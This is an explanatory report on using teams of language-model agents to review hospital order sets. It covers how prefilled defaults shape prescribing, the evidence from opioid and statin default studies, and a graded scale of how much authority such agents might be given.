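# Using teams of language-model agents to revise hospital order sets and clinical workflows

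## Order sets, defaults and language-model agents

An order set is a prepared list of orders for one condition, procedure or situation, from which a clinician selects. After a knee replacement, for example, the surgeon opens the hospital's order set for that operation, selects the orders that suit the patient and signs them together, instead of looking up each drug, blood test and nursing instruction separately. Order sets are usually part of the electronic health record (EHR), the software hospitals use to keep patient records and place orders. Like alerts and dose checks, they are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that guides clinicians' choices.

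In 2024 a group at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried giving part of the work of keeping order sets correct to several cooperating language-model agents. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*. Judging such a system requires knowing what an order set contains and how people revise one without agents.

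### One order set, line by line

Houston Methodist's *Knee Replacement Post-Op* (2022) is 35 printed pages long and covers care from the recovery room to discharge. The printout comes from a "POC environment", so the version used on the wards may have differed. Some lines from the printout are shown below as a clinician would first see them.

| Order | On opening | Already filled in |
|---|---|---|
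| Intake and output (a record of fluids in and out) | Ticked | Every shift for 48 hours |
| Naloxone, which reverses opioids | Ticked | 0.2 mg into a vein if breathing falls to 8 a minute or the patient is hard to rouse |
| Ondansetron, for nausea | Ticked | 4 mg every 8 hours as needed |
| Incentive spirometry (a breathing exercise) | Ticked | Hourly while awake, 10 times |
| Cefazolin, an antibiotic | Not ticked | 2 g, one dose; 3 g for patients above 120 kg |
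| Oxycodone, for moderate pain | Not ticked | 5 mg every 6 hours as needed; 2.5 mg from age 65 |
| Remove urinary catheter | Not ticked | 6:00 the next morning |
| Aspirin, against blood clots | Not ticked | 162 mg daily from the next day |
| Apixaban, against blood clots | Not ticked | 2.5 mg twice daily from the next day |
| Warfarin, against blood clots | Not ticked | Daily at 17:00, with no dose |

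The four ticked items are the only ones in the whole document. Hundreds of other lines are merely on offer.

A default is what happens if the clinician changes nothing, and order sets have two kinds. A pre-ticked order goes through unless someone removes it. A prefilled dose or duration takes effect only if someone selects that order and leaves the value unedited. In Houston, for example, apixaban is not pre-ticked, but its dose is 2.5 mg twice daily unless the clinician who selects it changes that. Both kinds of default can steer prescribing, so a revision that alters a single character may matter.

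A hospital can also require clinicians to make a choice without setting a default. The Houston set requires the clinician to pick a category of clot risk, with none ticked in advance. The category for hip and knee surgery lists seven drugs, also unticked, and the clinician may choose one or record a reason for giving none.

Benefis' *Total Knee Replacement Post Op* (2019), a paper form from a Montana health system, has different values from Houston's list for the same operation. Its aspirin dose is 325 mg twice a day, about four times Houston's daily amount. It continues cefazolin every 8 hours for 24 hours, where Houston gives one dose. Its warfarin line has 5 mg filled in, and it does not list apixaban. The form's pre-checked boxes work as defaults, because under its instructions those orders "will be followed unless lined out."

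Long lists also accumulate small errors. Three wound-care lines in the Houston knee set have "Hip(s)" filled in as the site, probably left over from a hip-replacement set. One intravenous fluid line has two rates, 75 and 100 mL an hour. The drugs for itching are grouped for patients over 77, from 70 to 76 and under 70, so no group covers a 77-year-old. At Benefis, the sleeping-aid line for trazodone reads "50 tablet", which surely should be 50 milligrams. Reading every line carefully is enough to find these errors, but deciding whether aspirin should be 162 mg or 650 mg a day requires outside evidence.

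### Why hospitals use them

Hospitals usually build order sets because clinicians working from memory leave things out. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Standardizing Postoperative DVT Prophylaxis After Hip Surgery* describes a hospital team that looked at 89 patients treated for hip fracture and found that 85% had gone home with either no clot prevention or aspirin alone, which current guidance does not recommend. The team then built an order set.

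The figures for insulin are better. *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management* (Gerwer, Bacani and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital program that introduced structured insulin order sets. The share of insulin orders that relied only on a "sliding scale", which treats high blood sugar after it has appeared, fell from 72% to 26%. Days with dangerously low blood sugar fell from 3.8% to 2.6% of patient-days. The program introduced treatment algorithms at the same time, so these improvements cannot be attributed to the order sets alone.

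The wider evidence for order sets is weaker than their popularity suggests. Naicker, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians*, cite a review of 36 studies of order sets in two widely used EHRs. Thirty of the studies reported favorable findings, but few had strong designs. Clinicians in the five Australian hospitals that Naicker and colleagues studied nevertheless used order sets 335,066 times in the first five months of 2021.

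### Why order sets go out of date

When a new drug arrives or an old one gains a new use, the order set stays the same and clinicians start ordering the drug separately. At Vanderbilt, for example, Liu and colleagues found that clinicians using order sets often had to order apixaban outside them.

Guidelines change too, and a single new recommendation can affect dozens of order sets. Bosserman, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe an example from City of Hope, an American cancer-care organization, in *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support*. When national guidance on chemotherapy nausea changed, City of Hope had to move some carboplatin treatments into the highest risk group and add another drug, olanzapine, as an option for that group.

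Drugs also leave the market, and an order set that still lists one produces orders the pharmacy cannot fill. It is hard to say how often this happens, but the Vanderbilt group thought it worth assigning one agent to check that drugs were still on sale.

Local practice also drifts, sometimes because of how order sets are maintained. In 2017, City of Hope standardized its anti-nausea orders into 26 oral and 26 intravenous sets. By 2022, a search found more than 157 regimens, because individual doctors had asked individual builders for their own versions and no one oversaw the whole collection.

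Vanderbilt maintains 1,496 order sets, each of which might be as long as the Houston one. According to Bosserman and colleagues, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organization, recommends a "biannual" review. Vanderbilt would have to review about three sets every working day if that means every two years, or about twelve if it means twice a year.

Reviewers who do work through a backlog of order sets find much to fix. At Thomas Jefferson University's cancer center, pharmacists checked the first 375 of 1,036 cancer-treatment orders and judged that 311, or 83%, needed updating. The US Oncology group reviewed 511 and found that it could remove or merge 51 and needed to edit the other 460. Some of the changes only tidied names and formats. Cancer regimens are also more complex than most order sets, so 83% is not a reliable estimate for a hospital's whole collection.

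### How people revise an order set

Suppose an orthopedic surgeon wants apixaban added to a knee-replacement order set. The request goes through roughly the steps below, though the details and sequence vary by hospital.

The surgeon requests a change by filing a ticket with the team that maintains the EHR, as clinicians at City of Hope do. A good ticket includes the order set, the line and the reason for the change.

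Each order set has a **clinical owner**, the department responsible for its content. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Duplicate Inflammatory Marker Use* describes a hospital whose pediatric division owns 49 order sets. When the division wanted fewer duplicate blood tests for inflammation, staff reviewed them all, found the tests in 14 and changed two. For apixaban, the owner decides who should get it, when it should start, and whether it should be preselected or only listed.

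A pharmacist checks the dose, whether the hospital stocks the drug, what to do if the patient's kidneys are failing, and whether the patient could be on two blood thinners at once. Houston's apixaban line comes with a second order for a pharmacist to monitor the treatment.

The hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which governs its use of drugs, considers the change. In the United States, the law partly requires this review, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) lets hospitals use order sets only after medical staff and the leaders of nursing and pharmacy have approved them.

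**Building.** An analyst enters the new line, with its dose, route, frequency, start time and screen position, in a copy of the EHR that is not in clinical use. The Houston set contains its clot-prevention block twice, so an analyst there would have to check that both changed. Two analysts at City of Hope spent 1,248 hours building and editing 133 cancer protocols, a little over nine hours per protocol. City of Hope builds before the committee meets, so that the committee approves the finished build.

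To test an order set, someone places the order for an invented patient and checks that the pharmacy and the nurses receive the correct order. At the Saudi hospital described in *Pharmacists as Interprofessional Collaborators and Leaders through Clinical Pathways*, putting order sets for 15 conditions into the ordering system took three months. A clinical pharmacist and the chair of the clinical-pathway team then checked them for accuracy.

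**Release.** The analyst copies the change into the live EHR and the hospital tells its staff. A typical notice, Salem Health's *Change to VTE prophylaxis orders reduces confusion, errors*, gives a start date, shows the screen before and after, and names a person to call. Salem Health was removing two post-surgery blood-thinner orders from its admission sets because clinicians were ordering them by accident, but it kept them in the post-operative sets. If a release goes wrong, the hospital needs to restore the earlier version of the order set (a rollback).

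Changing order sets is slow. *Facilitation as an effective strategy to reduce excessive antibiotic prophylaxis* reports a cluster randomized trial, meaning one that assigns groups such as wards or hospitals, rather than individual patients, to each version of an intervention. The children's hospitals in the trial completed 66 of the 87 order-set changes they attempted, and the median change took five months.

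### Where the agents come in

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue any text it is given. If it is given the knee-replacement list and asked what is missing, it may answer that apixaban should be added as an alternative. Like the surgeon's ticket, this answer is a suggestion, meaning one proposed change to one order set, such as adding a drug or removing a test.

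An agent is a language model given a role, instructions and tools, which works through a task in several steps. For example, an agent doing the clinical owner's read-through might first work out from the title which patients the set is for, then go through the orders one at a time, and finally list what looks outdated or missing. Each step's output becomes part of the model's input for the next. The model can be a general-purpose one. Vanderbilt's agents all ran on the same model with different instructions, and the group did no extra training.

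An agent uses tool calls to reach anything outside its own text. The model writes a short request in a fixed format, naming a tool and what to look up. Conventional software then runs the request and returns the result to the model as text. For example, Vanderbilt's medication agent queried RxNav, a US government drug database, for a drug's class and searched the web to see whether the product was still available.

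In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents fetched for the question as well as from what it learned in training, much as the clinical owner consults the guideline. For a question about clot prevention after knee replacement, software searches a collection of guidelines and articles for the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. The Vanderbilt system fetched the five closest documents. This is useful for order sets because a guideline published last month can be added to the collection today without retraining the model. However, the search still has to find the right passage, and the model has to interpret it correctly.

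Several agents with separate roles that pass work to one another form a multi-agent system. The system needs an orchestrator, an agent or program that decides which agent works next and combines the results, as the ticket's coordinator does among people. At Vanderbilt, a manager agent chose which agent spoke next, every other agent received its output, and a separate agent wrote the final list. A fixed script could fill the manager agent's role.

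A reviewer, who is a clinician, pharmacist or decision-support specialist, then judges the suggestion. How much happens before the reviewer sees anything depends on the agents' authority level, which is what they may do without a person: report a problem, propose a change, draft it in the EHR, or put it into use. Review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hospitals can learn something about a system before anyone relies on it through silent running, which means running it on live data while hiding its output from the clinicians giving care.

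### Orders for one patient, or the template for all

The term "ordering agent" covers two quite different products. One drafts orders for a single patient. For example, it might read in a woman's chart that her kidneys are failing and propose the reduced dose of enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. A clinician who knows her reads the draft and decides whether to sign it, probably within minutes.

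The other kind revises the template and may never see a patient's chart. It works from the order set, the literature and perhaps counts of what clinicians order, and its changes affect every later user of the set. In the Australian hospitals, one set, for acute pain, accounted for more than a third of all order-set use (some 325,000 uses) across the three five-month periods that Naicker and colleagues counted. A wrong dose in that template would have affected many patients, and each clinician, seeing only a few of them, would have had little chance of noticing a pattern. No patient is waiting for a template change, however, so there is time for a pharmacist and a committee to review it, and for a test build, before it reaches a ward.

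We therefore can't infer much about one kind from results for the other. An agent can be good at detecting failing kidneys from a chart but unable to judge which of seven blood thinners a hospital should list first. The two can also overlap, since a drafting agent that starts from the hospital's own order set will copy whatever defaults the last template revision left there, including mistakes.

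## What changing a default does to prescribing

In October 2020, researchers at Michigan Medicine lowered the default opioid prescription after a tonsillectomy from 30 doses to 12 in the order set that pediatric ear, nose and throat surgeons use when sending patients home. They deliberately told no one. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, summarize the results for patients aged 12 to 25. The share of prescriptions for 12 doses rose by 45 percentage points and the number of doses prescribed fell by 29%, relative to another service that kept its old settings. Neither patients' pain control nor their use of health care for pain changed. A year later, Chua interviewed 16 of the surgeons. None had noticed the new default, though ten had written at least one 12-dose prescription.

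### Why a default carries more weight than advice

Advice has an effect only if a clinician reads it, accepts it and acts on it, and often this doesn't happen. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 108 studies in which clinical decision support raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by only 5.8%. It also reports that clinicians override between 46% and 100% of alerts. The paper itself reviews 18 hospital studies, one of which comes close to directly comparing advice with a changed default. In that study, a flu-vaccination reminder on nurses' task lists made no difference by itself. When the hospital combined the reminder with a preselected vaccination order at discharge, 36% of patients got the vaccine, compared with fewer than 5% of comparison patients the year before.

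Prescribers accept defaults partly because rejecting one takes effort, which Raban and colleagues call an "effort tax". It may take only a few keystrokes, but a resident in Michigan who was moving quickly between operations told Chua, "We're not gonna override things."

A default also looks like a recommendation. Clinicians tend to assume that whoever filled in the number had a reason for it. As another Michigan resident said of the hospital's EHR, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." This trust is reasonable when a committee has studied the question but not when the number is left over from an older version of the order set, and clinicians can't tell from the screen which is the case.

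Finally, a default applies every time a prescriber places the order. Michigan's residents rotate through the pediatric service for three months at a time, so within a few months of a lecture on opioids, most residents on the service would not have heard it. The default of 12 doses was in place on each new resident's first day.

### Listing, ticking, filling in and removing

A hospital can tick an order in advance or fill in a dose or quantity. It can also list a new item unticked, which does nothing until someone selects it, or remove a default, so that the clinician has to decide and then tick the box or type the number.

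Raban and colleagues collected most of the examples below. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the statin default. The opioid figures come from *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) and *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018).

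| Change | What the hospital did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Added a second type of stomach-acid drug to an admission set | 0% of patients received it | 20% |
| Listing | Added regularly scheduled acetaminophen to the same set | 0% had the order | No change |
| Ticking | Preselected a platelet count after platelet transfusions | 7.0% of transfusions had one | 59.4% |
| Ticking | Preselected a breathing test for asthma admissions | 18.8% of patients had the order | 55.9% |
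| Filling in | Set statin prescriptions to 90 days | 70.7% were for 90 days | 91.7% |
| Filling in | Put 10 tablets in a blank opioid quantity | 20.6% were for 10 tablets | 43.3% |
| Removing | Unticked continuous heart monitoring | 79.1% of patients had the order | 21.3% |
| Removing | Blanked a 20-tablet opioid quantity | 50% were for 20 tablets | 23% |

The hospitals, orders and starting points all differ, so these figures give only a rough ranking of the changes. Ticking and unticking orders seem to affect prescribing most, and listing them least. Position on a list may matter too, but the evidence is poor. When one hospital moved an intravenous fluid to the top of its list, use of that fluid fell from 17% to 4% of patients, which the researchers attributed to a different mix of patients.

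The platelet example is unusually convincing because the hospital undid the change. Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2015), in *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets*, report that the rate dropped back to 7.5% once the order returned to "optional". A general trend in medical practice is unlikely to have risen and fallen on the same dates as the default changes. However, a large effect is not always good. Raban and colleagues mention a study in which the change was reversed because ordering had shifted further than was probably appropriate.

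A default quantity can lead some clinicians to prescribe more and others to prescribe less. In the two emergency departments that Delgado and colleagues studied, a default of 10 tablets doubled 10-tablet opioid prescriptions and made prescriptions for 11 to 20 tablets less common. The average number of tablets did not change, according to Raban and colleagues, possibly because some clinicians who would have written fewer than 10 now accepted 10. A reviewer shown only the doubling would think the default had cut opioid use.

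Making 90 days the default supply for statins increased 90-day prescribing, as intended. Mehta and colleagues estimated the increase at 20.3 percentage points by comparing statins with levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose default stayed the same. Before the change, Hispanic patients were 19.9 points less likely than white patients to get a 90-day supply; afterwards the gap was 6.9 points. About 8% of prescriptions were still for 30 days, so clinicians and patients who wanted a shorter supply could get one.

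Hospitals can also remove a line from an order set. When an English intensive care unit deleted a starch-based fluid from its admission set, use fell from 54.1% of patients a month to 3.1% and stayed low for 42 months. Another hospital cut blood testing by 8.5% when it stopped daily tests from repeating automatically, but within a year clinicians were ordering as many as before.

All nine default changes in the review by Raban and colleagues improved care by the studies' own measures. I am wary of this result because only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias, and hospitals probably write up their failures less often than their successes.

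### A randomized trial of a 10-tablet default

The best test of a prescribing default was a cluster randomized trial at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx between June 2016 and June 2018. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, included all 32 of its primary care sites and all four of its emergency departments. They matched similar sites and randomly chose which would get the new default. At 18 sites, every new prescription for a common short-acting opioid had the quantity preset to 10 tablets. The other 18 kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank. Clinicians at all sites could enter any quantity.

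The analysis covered 21,331 patients, each with one new prescription, from six months before the change to 18 months after it. At the sites with the new default, prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%, an increase of 15.8 percentage points. At the comparison sites, where the default did not change, they rose from 28.4% to 36.0%. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves 8.2 points. After adjustment for differences among sites, prescribers and patients, the effect was 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2).

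The trial also found a drop of about two tablets per prescription, but this result depends heavily on the adjustment. The raw average fell more at the comparison sites, from 45.1 tablets to 34.7, than at the sites with the new default, where it fell from 32.2 to 25.3.

A smaller default could leave patients in pain and lead them to return for more medication. Bachhuber and colleagues therefore counted repeat prescriptions, primary care visits, emergency visits and hospital stays over the next 30 days, and found no significant difference in any of them. This is reassuring but does not rule out harm. Only about 1% of patients were hospitalized, and the confidence interval for that outcome includes an increase of up to 0.4 percentage points, which would be large relative to 1%.

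In an exploratory analysis, patients prescribed schedule II opioids, the more tightly controlled group that includes oxycodone, fared worse under the new default than patients prescribed other opioids. The default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 points higher for them, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. Exploratory results often fail to replicate, but ten tablets may have been too few for some of these patients.

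The effect was much smaller than in Michigan, partly because the two studies counted different things and more than a third of the Bronx prescriptions were already for 10 tablets or fewer. The Michigan order set also served one operation, on a service where surgeons already prescribed in much the same way. The Bronx default covered back pain, abdominal pain, arthritis and many other conditions, so clinicians had more reasons to change it.

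A second randomized study, by Montoy and colleagues, varied the default number of pills. According to NEJM Journal Watch, two California emergency departments switched at random every four weeks among defaults of 5, 10 and 15 pills and no default. The study covered 20 weeks and 4,320 prescriptions, including the periods before and after. Wang reports in *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing* that the lower default was associated with fewer pills in more than half of the comparisons. This supports the Bronx result and also suggests that small differences between defaults do not always matter.

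### Why the before-and-after studies are weaker

Most studies of defaults only compare prescribing before and after a change. Three of these cover emergency departments with a 20-tablet opioid default.

Santistevan and colleagues studied a department that replaced the default quantity with a blank field in January 2014 without telling its clinicians. The median prescription fell from 20 tablets to 15. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports lowering the default to 12 tablets instead and announcing the change by email and at staff meetings. The average prescription fell 14%, from 14 tablets to 12, so telling clinicians about a new default does not seem to cancel its effect.

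The most recent study, *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026), uses data from a Memphis trauma center in 2017 and 2018. After the hospital removed the default, the average prescription fell 15%, from 18.16 tablets to 15.35. Senior surgeons and emergency clinicians of every rank prescribed less, but surgical residents and the surgical department's nurse practitioners and physician assistants barely changed how much they prescribed. They may have kept writing prescriptions for 20 tablets out of habit.

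None of the three had a comparison group, and American doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids throughout this period. In the Bronx trial, the average prescription at the comparison sites shrank by 23% even though their default stayed the same. That is a larger drop in average tablets than followed any of the three changes. If those sites had put up a poster about opioids when the new default started elsewhere, a before-and-after study would have credited the poster with the drop.

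The direction of the effect is still believable. In the study by Santistevan and colleagues, prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell by more than half, while those for more than 20 rose slightly, from 7.1% to 8.8%. Removing a number that clinicians had been accepting might produce that rise, but general caution would not. The size of the effect is much less certain, because opioid prescriptions in that department also fell from 152 to 107 per 1,000 discharged adults, which the blank box is unlikely to explain.

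Lord and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which removing a default made little difference, probably because the default was already relatively low, at 15 tablets. If so, a default matters most when it is far from what clinicians would otherwise choose.

Hospitals have also used this approach for drugs other than opioids. *Defaults by Design* (Chandler, Cubillos and colleagues, 2026) describes five emergency departments that set the default antibiotic prescription to five days. The average supply fell from 7.9 days to 6.9, and return visits within 30 days stayed at about 18%. This was another before-and-after study, and an average of 6.9 days means many patients still received more than five days of antibiotics.

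People chose every default in these studies. A default proposed by an agent would probably have a similar effect on prescribing, because clinicians would see the same filled-in box. The studies do not show whether agents propose good defaults.

### When the default is wrong

Prescribers' tendency to accept defaults spreads bad defaults as well as good ones. Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, held focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 physicians at two English hospital organizations. When a physician picked a drug, the software could propose a complete order, and physicians sometimes accepted one they had not intended. One physician guessed that "30–40%" of pharmacists' messages were about doses that differed from the standard one.

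Admissions wards had particular trouble because a doctor admitting a patient needs to record what that patient already takes, but the default fills in the standard dose. If the patient takes a different dose and the doctor leaves the default in place, the mistake is hard to spot because a standard dose looks normal. A physician who later took over such a patient could not tell whether a colleague had changed the dose on purpose or had just accepted the default.

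Choosing from a list can go wrong in a similar way. Pharmacists told Pontefract and colleagues that prescribers left one inhaler set to the "Accuhaler" version because it came first alphabetically. A pharmacist in *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system* made a similar point about doctors prescribing insulin.

The best-known case happened in 2013 at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Pablo Garcia, aged 16, was there for a colonoscopy and needed one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic he took regularly. A pharmacist asked the resident to correct the original order so that the dose would be 160 mg. The resident typed 160, but the EHR defaulted to the last unit used, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. The resulting order was for 38½ tablets. Robert Wachter,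 a UCSF physician, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, and *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) retells it.

Several people could have stopped the order. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports that the EHR produced alerts, but clinicians saw so many trivial ones that they often overrode them, and both the physician and the pharmacist let the order through. A robot packed the tablets. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed large to the nurse, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode instead, and the scan confirmed the number. The boy swallowed all the tablets, and some hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

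The barcode check worked as designed, comparing the tablets with the order, but the order was wrong. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the fault lay in a unit setting, not in an order set. But few dosing errors are as visible as half a cup of tablets. A nurse would have much less reason to question the wrong daily dose of aspirin in an order set.

### How one wrong default adds up

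Suppose, using made-up numbers, that clinicians use an order set 10,000 times a year and one of its defaults is wrong for 3% of patients, perhaps a blood-thinner dose that is too high for people with failing kidneys. Suppose also that clinicians notice and correct 80% of these errors.

- Patients for whom the default is wrong: 10,000 × 0.03 = 300
- Patients whose clinician corrects it: 300 × 0.80 = 240
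- Patients who receive the wrong order: 300 − 240 = **60 a year**

The 80% catch rate is the least certain figure. If clinicians catch only 60%, the number of wrong orders doubles to 120. The 10,000 applies only if the order is pre-ticked. If the dose is instead prefilled on a line that clinicians select a quarter of the time, and the patients are otherwise similar, 15 patients a year receive the wrong order at the 80% catch rate.

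If 200 clinicians share the work equally, each uses the order set 50 times a year, sees one or two patients a year for whom the default is wrong, and fails to correct it about once every three years. Someone would have to count these errors across the whole hospital to find the pattern. If the default were then fixed five months after the request, the median time for order-set changes in the children's hospitals trial, another 25 patients would receive the wrong order in the meantime.

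A default that is wrong for 3% of patients may still be worth having if it replaces one that was wrong for 5%. If the old default led to 100 wrong orders a year and clinicians catch the same share of errors with the new one, the number falls to 60. But those 60 patients may be different people from the original 100, and the type of harm may differ too. Sixty excessive doses of a blood thinner could kill someone, whereas sixty unnecessary platelet counts waste money and a little blood.

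## Choosing the task and how much authority the agents get

Vendors now sell agents for many hospital jobs besides order-set review. Errors are more serious in some of these jobs than in others, and some errors go unnoticed for much longer.

### What a mistake costs in each job

Scheduling is the simplest job to give agents. *Newsweek Explores Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a page from Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, describes agents that check in with patients after missed appointments and schedule lab work. Agents also help with prior authorization, in which an insurer approves coverage for a treatment in advance. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that Summit Health, an American medical group, used Epic's tools to cut the time it spends submitting authorization requests by 42%.

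Other jobs are closer to clinical judgment. Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026) advertises one agent that sorts referrals by urgency and finds each patient a suitable appointment, and another that recommends tests and prescriptions for a clinician to review. A third ranks reports of safety incidents so staff can investigate the worst first. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, has an agent that searches clinical notes for adverse events, meaning harm from treatment.

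The table compares these jobs with order-set review. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Job | What an error costs | When it shows | Can the hospital undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | A wasted or missed visit | Within days | Yes, by rebooking |
| Prior authorization | A refusal, and later treatment | When the insurer replies | Mostly, by resubmitting |
| Referral triage | An urgent patient waits too long | When the patient gets worse | It can move the appointment but not recover the lost weeks |
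| Finding adverse events | An injury goes uninvestigated | Perhaps never, since a miss looks like an uneventful stay | Yes, if someone searches the notes again |
| Drafting one patient's orders | A wrong drug, dose or test | Within minutes, if the clinician reads the draft | Yes, until the patient has received it |
| Order-set review | A wrong default for every later user of the set | Possibly after years | It can restore the template but not take back the doses |

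*When the software stops asking*, a newsletter article from AI Health Pulse, suggests letting agents perform reversible actions, such as booking a follow-up visit, but only propose irreversible ones. Under this rule, a change to an order set can wrongly look reversible, because an analyst may need only a few minutes to restore the old version of the template. Restoring it doesn't undo the harm to a patient who has already bled on the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

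How soon people notice an error matters as much. ECU Health, a North Carolina health system, uses an agent that summarizes patients' records before discharge meetings. Users complained right after launch that the summaries were too long, and ECU fixed them immediately, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). A plausible but wrong dose in an order set would probably draw no such complaint.

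### Five levels of authority

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter for leaders of academic medical centers, describes a spectrum of autonomy. At one end, software drafts text that a clinician checks word by word. Further along, it starts actions, such as routing a message, without approval for each step. At the far end, it writes to the medication list or the order queue based on its own reasoning.

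That spectrum covers one patient's record. For order sets, it is more useful to ask how far a change can go before a person has to approve it. Suppose a knee-replacement set lacks apixaban, as the Benefis form did.

| Authority level | What the agents may do | In the knee-replacement set |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Point out a problem | Note that apixaban is missing |
| Propose | Recommend a specific change | Suggest listing apixaban, 2.5 mg twice daily, unticked |
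| Draft | Build the change in a test copy | Add the line to a copy of the EHR that is not in clinical use |
| Bounded release | Put certain kinds of change into use | Remove a discontinued product, but leave apixaban to people |
| Open release | Put any change into use | Add apixaban, and tick it if the agents judge that best |

**Report.** A false alarm at this level takes up only a few minutes of a pharmacist's time, so reporting is a sensible place to start. It also suits errors that careful reading can find, such as the Houston fluid line with two infusion rates. But someone still has to work out the corrections, and a hospital with 1,496 order sets could soon have a list of several thousand problems and nobody free to fix them.

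Agents at this level **propose** specific changes, which a reviewer can accept, edit or reject. A specific suggestion is quicker to judge than a complaint. The Vanderbilt agents worked at this level. However, a proposed dose may influence the reviewer much as a prefilled dose influences a prescriber. A busy pharmacist may do less checking when asked "Is 2.5 mg right?" than when asked "What should the dose be?"

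**Draft.** An agent that builds the change could save an analyst's time, which at City of Hope was about nine hours per cancer protocol, and the committee could review the actual screen. But a finished build can include changes nobody asked for. An agent might edit one copy of Houston's clot-prevention block and miss the other, or edit a block that several order sets share. Reviewers would need a list of every changed field, produced by ordinary software that compares the two versions, because the agent's own summary could leave something out. The agent's account should also have no permission to write to the live EHR, which is stronger protection than an instruction not to.

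**Bounded release.** Letting agents make corrections that seem too trivial for a committee would free people for harder questions, but it is difficult to decide which corrections are trivial. Changing "Hip(s)" to "Knee(s)" on a wound-care line is probably safe. Changing "50 tablet" to "50 mg" on the Benefis trazodone line also looks like fixing a typo, but it changes a dose. Removing a line can matter too, as the English hospital found when it deleted a starch-based fluid from its admission set.

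Workable limits on the agents' authority have to be narrow enough for ordinary software to enforce. A hospital might let agents hide a product only if the pharmacy's own records list it as discontinued, it is not preselected in the order set, and the set still offers another product with the same drug, route and strength. The set's clinical owner would get a notice the same day. American hospitals would still have to reconcile this permission with the federal rule that clinical leaders approve order sets.

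**Open release** is the fastest arrangement. If a guideline changed overnight, every affected order set could match it by morning. But if the agents misread the guideline, the error would reach every affected set just as quickly, and clinicians ordering for real patients would be the first who could catch it.

### What Oracle and Epic offered by late 2026

Oracle, which also sells an EHR, added order drafting to its Clinical AI Agent in February 2026. According to Oracle (2026), the software listens to an appointment and drafts orders for lab tests, imaging, prescriptions and follow-up visits, which the physician reviews and approves. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* also lists referrals.

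The software completes an order using the patient's earlier orders, the physician's favorites and the organization's ordering preferences. A dose that the doctor never said may therefore come from the doctor's habits or the hospital's settings. Oracle calls the drafted orders "highly accurate" but gives no error rate in its announcement.

In August, Oracle (2026) added suggested billing codes, dictation and chart summaries, with clinicians confirming the codes before submission. Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Unveils Upstream AI Revenue Cycle Portfolio*, reports a September announcement about prior authorization and coding. Buyers should check which features are available to them, because Oracle's product page lists referral coordination and drafting prior authorizations as "planned". Oracle cautions in a footnote that some planned features "should not be relied upon in making purchasing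 decisions."

Epic released a similar visit tool, AI Charting, two days after Oracle. It listens to the visit and drafts the clinician's note and suggested orders, according to Awesome Capital's *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026).

Epic's Agent Factory is more relevant to order sets because hospitals can use it to build their own agents without writing code. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that early adopters were using it in August and that Epic planned to make it widely available in 2027. An Epic executive told MedCity News that new tools sometimes go from concept to deployment in days or weeks, much faster than a typical order-set change. A hospital could therefore have an agent running long before it has agreed on what the agent may change.

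The labels on these products can overstate how much authority the agents have. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) refers to "autonomous agents handling inpatient pharmacy" at Advocate Health, a large American hospital system. In HLTH's fuller account, the pharmacy agent reads a patient's history, medications and notes and writes a summary, which a pharmacist uses when verifying orders. This is useful, but it is close to "report" on the scale above.

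Epic is also connecting its agents to other software. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, describes a feature that lets Epic's agents, and agents that hospitals build in Agent Factory, read information and perform tasks in outside applications. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its EHR through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to data and tools.

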